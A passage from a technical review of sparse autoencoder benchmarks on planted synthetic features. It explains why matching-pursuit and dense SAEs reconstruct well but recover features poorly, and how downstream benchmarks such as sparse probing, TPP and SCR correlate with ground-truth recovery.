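Matching-pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder. They pick the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what remains. This lets them fit an input closely with any large dictionary, even a random one. In 256 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.22 with a given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 5 per cent of its squared length. The table extends this rough calculation to 25 steps, the L0 the researchers used when they varied the dimension.

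| Dimensions | Cosine of the closest random direction | Variance explained after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.09 | about 20% |
| 768 | 0.13 | about 35% |
| 256 | 0.22 | about 70% |

With fewer dimensions, the planted features overlap more, and a matching-pursuit SAE can explain more of the variance without finding any of them. This fits the benchmark, where its explained variance rose with overlap while its GT-MCC and F1 fell. A one-pass encoder with random directions also explains more variance as overlap increases, but the gain is smaller. With 25 latents in 256 dimensions, its estimated explained variance is about 45 per cent.

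Correlations between features have a similar but milder effect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened these correlations, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, and F1 fell slightly. They take this as a sign of hedging, since a latent that mixes features reconstructs more when those features fire together more often.

Plain TopK was not among the five designs, so these results don't contradict its success in the rerun by Korznikov and colleagues. Matryoshka SAEs, however, came last in the rerun and first in the benchmark's own results. The scores may measure different things. With 4,096 latents, an average over all 16,384 planted features could not exceed about 0.36, so Korznikov and colleagues, whose TopK score was 0.825, must have either trained wider dictionaries or averaged over latents.

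### Near-perfect reconstruction with dense codes

Plascencia found the widest gap between reconstruction and recovery. The 200 SAEs in the main experiment reconstructed the inputs almost perfectly. Their errors imply an explained variance above 0.998 at every setting, given how many features fire and how strongly. Yet even the best setting matched only 3.6 per cent of the planted features.

However, the SAEs were far from sparse. At each setting, the share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the share of planted features active. Even the sparsest SAEs with 256 latents used about 75 of them per input, when about 6 planted features were active. Because 75 is more than the number of dimensions in the space, the active latents can be combined to fit an input closely even if none of them is a planted feature. Plascencia calls this combination of tiny error, dense firing and poor matching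 the diffuse phase.

L0 could therefore have revealed this failure. An experimenter who saw 75 active latents in a 64-dimensional space would have reason to distrust the dictionary, however small the reconstruction error. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, L0 matched the data exactly, so it did not indicate the poor recovery.

Plascencia tested two simple explanations for the poor recovery, using 256 latents and the L1 penalty that gave the highest median best cosine. The first was that training had stopped too early, but doubling it from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. The second was the unusual optimiser, which used the whole dataset for every update. Ordinary training on small random batches reached a median of 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and stayed there.

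The small-batch version took about a sixtieth of the time, so Plascencia used it for the planned experiment, which ran each of 165 combinations of penalty, width and nesting 20 times. None of the 3,300 SAEs recovered the whole dictionary, though 1,100 of them had only 128 latents, too few to do so. The best combination matched 4.6 per cent of the features.

Making more of the features into parent-child pairs hardly changed the results. This is surprising if absorption is the main obstacle, but the change also made the children rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of rarer children.

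It is unclear whether these dictionaries have a lower loss than the planted one. The reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, and the L1 term then declined very slowly as the directions rotated. The planted dictionary might have a lower loss that training never reaches, or a one-pass encoder might be unable to use it well. Theory predicts the best dictionary only for two features and an ideal encoder. Plascencia leaves the question open and says the results describe trained SAEs, not the best possible solutions to the objective.

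### Benchmarks that track recovery, and some that reverse

Since reconstruction and L0 can be misleading, researchers also judge SAEs with downstream benchmarks. Chanin tested whether these benchmarks agree with recovery on planted data, using 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents that covered the five designs above at seven values of L0. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and GT-MCC. Its columns give the number of latents the classifier may use in sparse probing, or the number the experimenter removes in TPP and SCR.

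| Benchmark and type of task | 1 or 10 latents | 4 or 100 latents | 16 or 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features with room in the SAE | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of such features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single features without room | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, features with room | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features without room | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
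| SCR, features with room | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Chanin treats the 4,096 most common planted features as the ones the SAE has room for. Tasks about the other features serve as a control, because a benchmark should not give an SAE a high score on features it has no latents for.

Sparse probing passes this test because it correlates with GT-MCC for features the SAE can represent and is nearly uncorrelated with it for the others. With 35 SAEs, correlations between about −0.33 and 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

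At its usual setting of 10 latents, TPP has no relation to GT-MCC for features the SAE has room for, but it follows GT-MCC better for features the SAE doesn't have room for. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some kind of mixing between the two groups. For the first group, TPP's correlation with detection F1 is negative at all three settings, between −0.69 and −0.49.

SCR correlates fairly well with GT-MCC at 10 latents, but at 500 the correlation is negative, and better dictionaries get lower scores. Even at 10 latents, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the planted data in reasonable ways.

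TPP is also noisy. Chanin scored one public SAE five times with different random seeds. At 50 latents, TPP averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, while the sae-probes version of sparse probing averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002.

Two of the other benchmarks, autointerp and RAVEL, can't run on planted data. Autointerp needs text that a language model can describe, and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers the experimenter can change. Their relation to recovery is therefore unknown.

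Reconstruction error separated the SAEs more clearly and steadily than any benchmark did during training on Gemma-2-2B. But it can be a poor guide to recovery. On the planted benchmark, matching-pursuit SAEs have lower reconstruction error than Matryoshka SAEs, even though the Matryoshka SAEs recover the planted features better.

### The objection about width

A critic could object that many of these tests are unfair because they guarantee an imperfect dictionary. For example, an SAE with 4,096 latents can't learn all 16,384 features.

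GT-MCC leaves out the features that a narrow SAE has no latents for, which partly answers the objection. The objection is stronger against the loss, because an SAE with too few latents can reconstruct better by hedging than by learning each feature cleanly. In that case, minimizing the loss favors a dictionary with a lower GT-MCC.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard it as the purpose of the benchmark. If SAEs for language models are always too narrow, as they argue, an SAE that mixes features under these conditions will also mix them in practice. They want designs or training methods that recover features cleanly even when there are too many to fit. The Matryoshka results suggest that doing so requires worse reconstruction.

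Their answer depends on the claim that language models have more features than any SAE has latents. Nobody can count those features, but Chanin and colleagues note that even extremely wide SAEs appear to miss some.

Korznikov and colleagues and Plascencia both saw poor recovery even in SAEs with at least one latent per planted feature, so an SAE doesn't have to be too narrow to fail. The SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* did learn all 50 features exactly when it had enough latents and the right L0, but those features were perpendicular to one another. An experimenter could measure the effect of width on the public benchmark by training the same designs with both 16,384 latents and the recommended 4,096.
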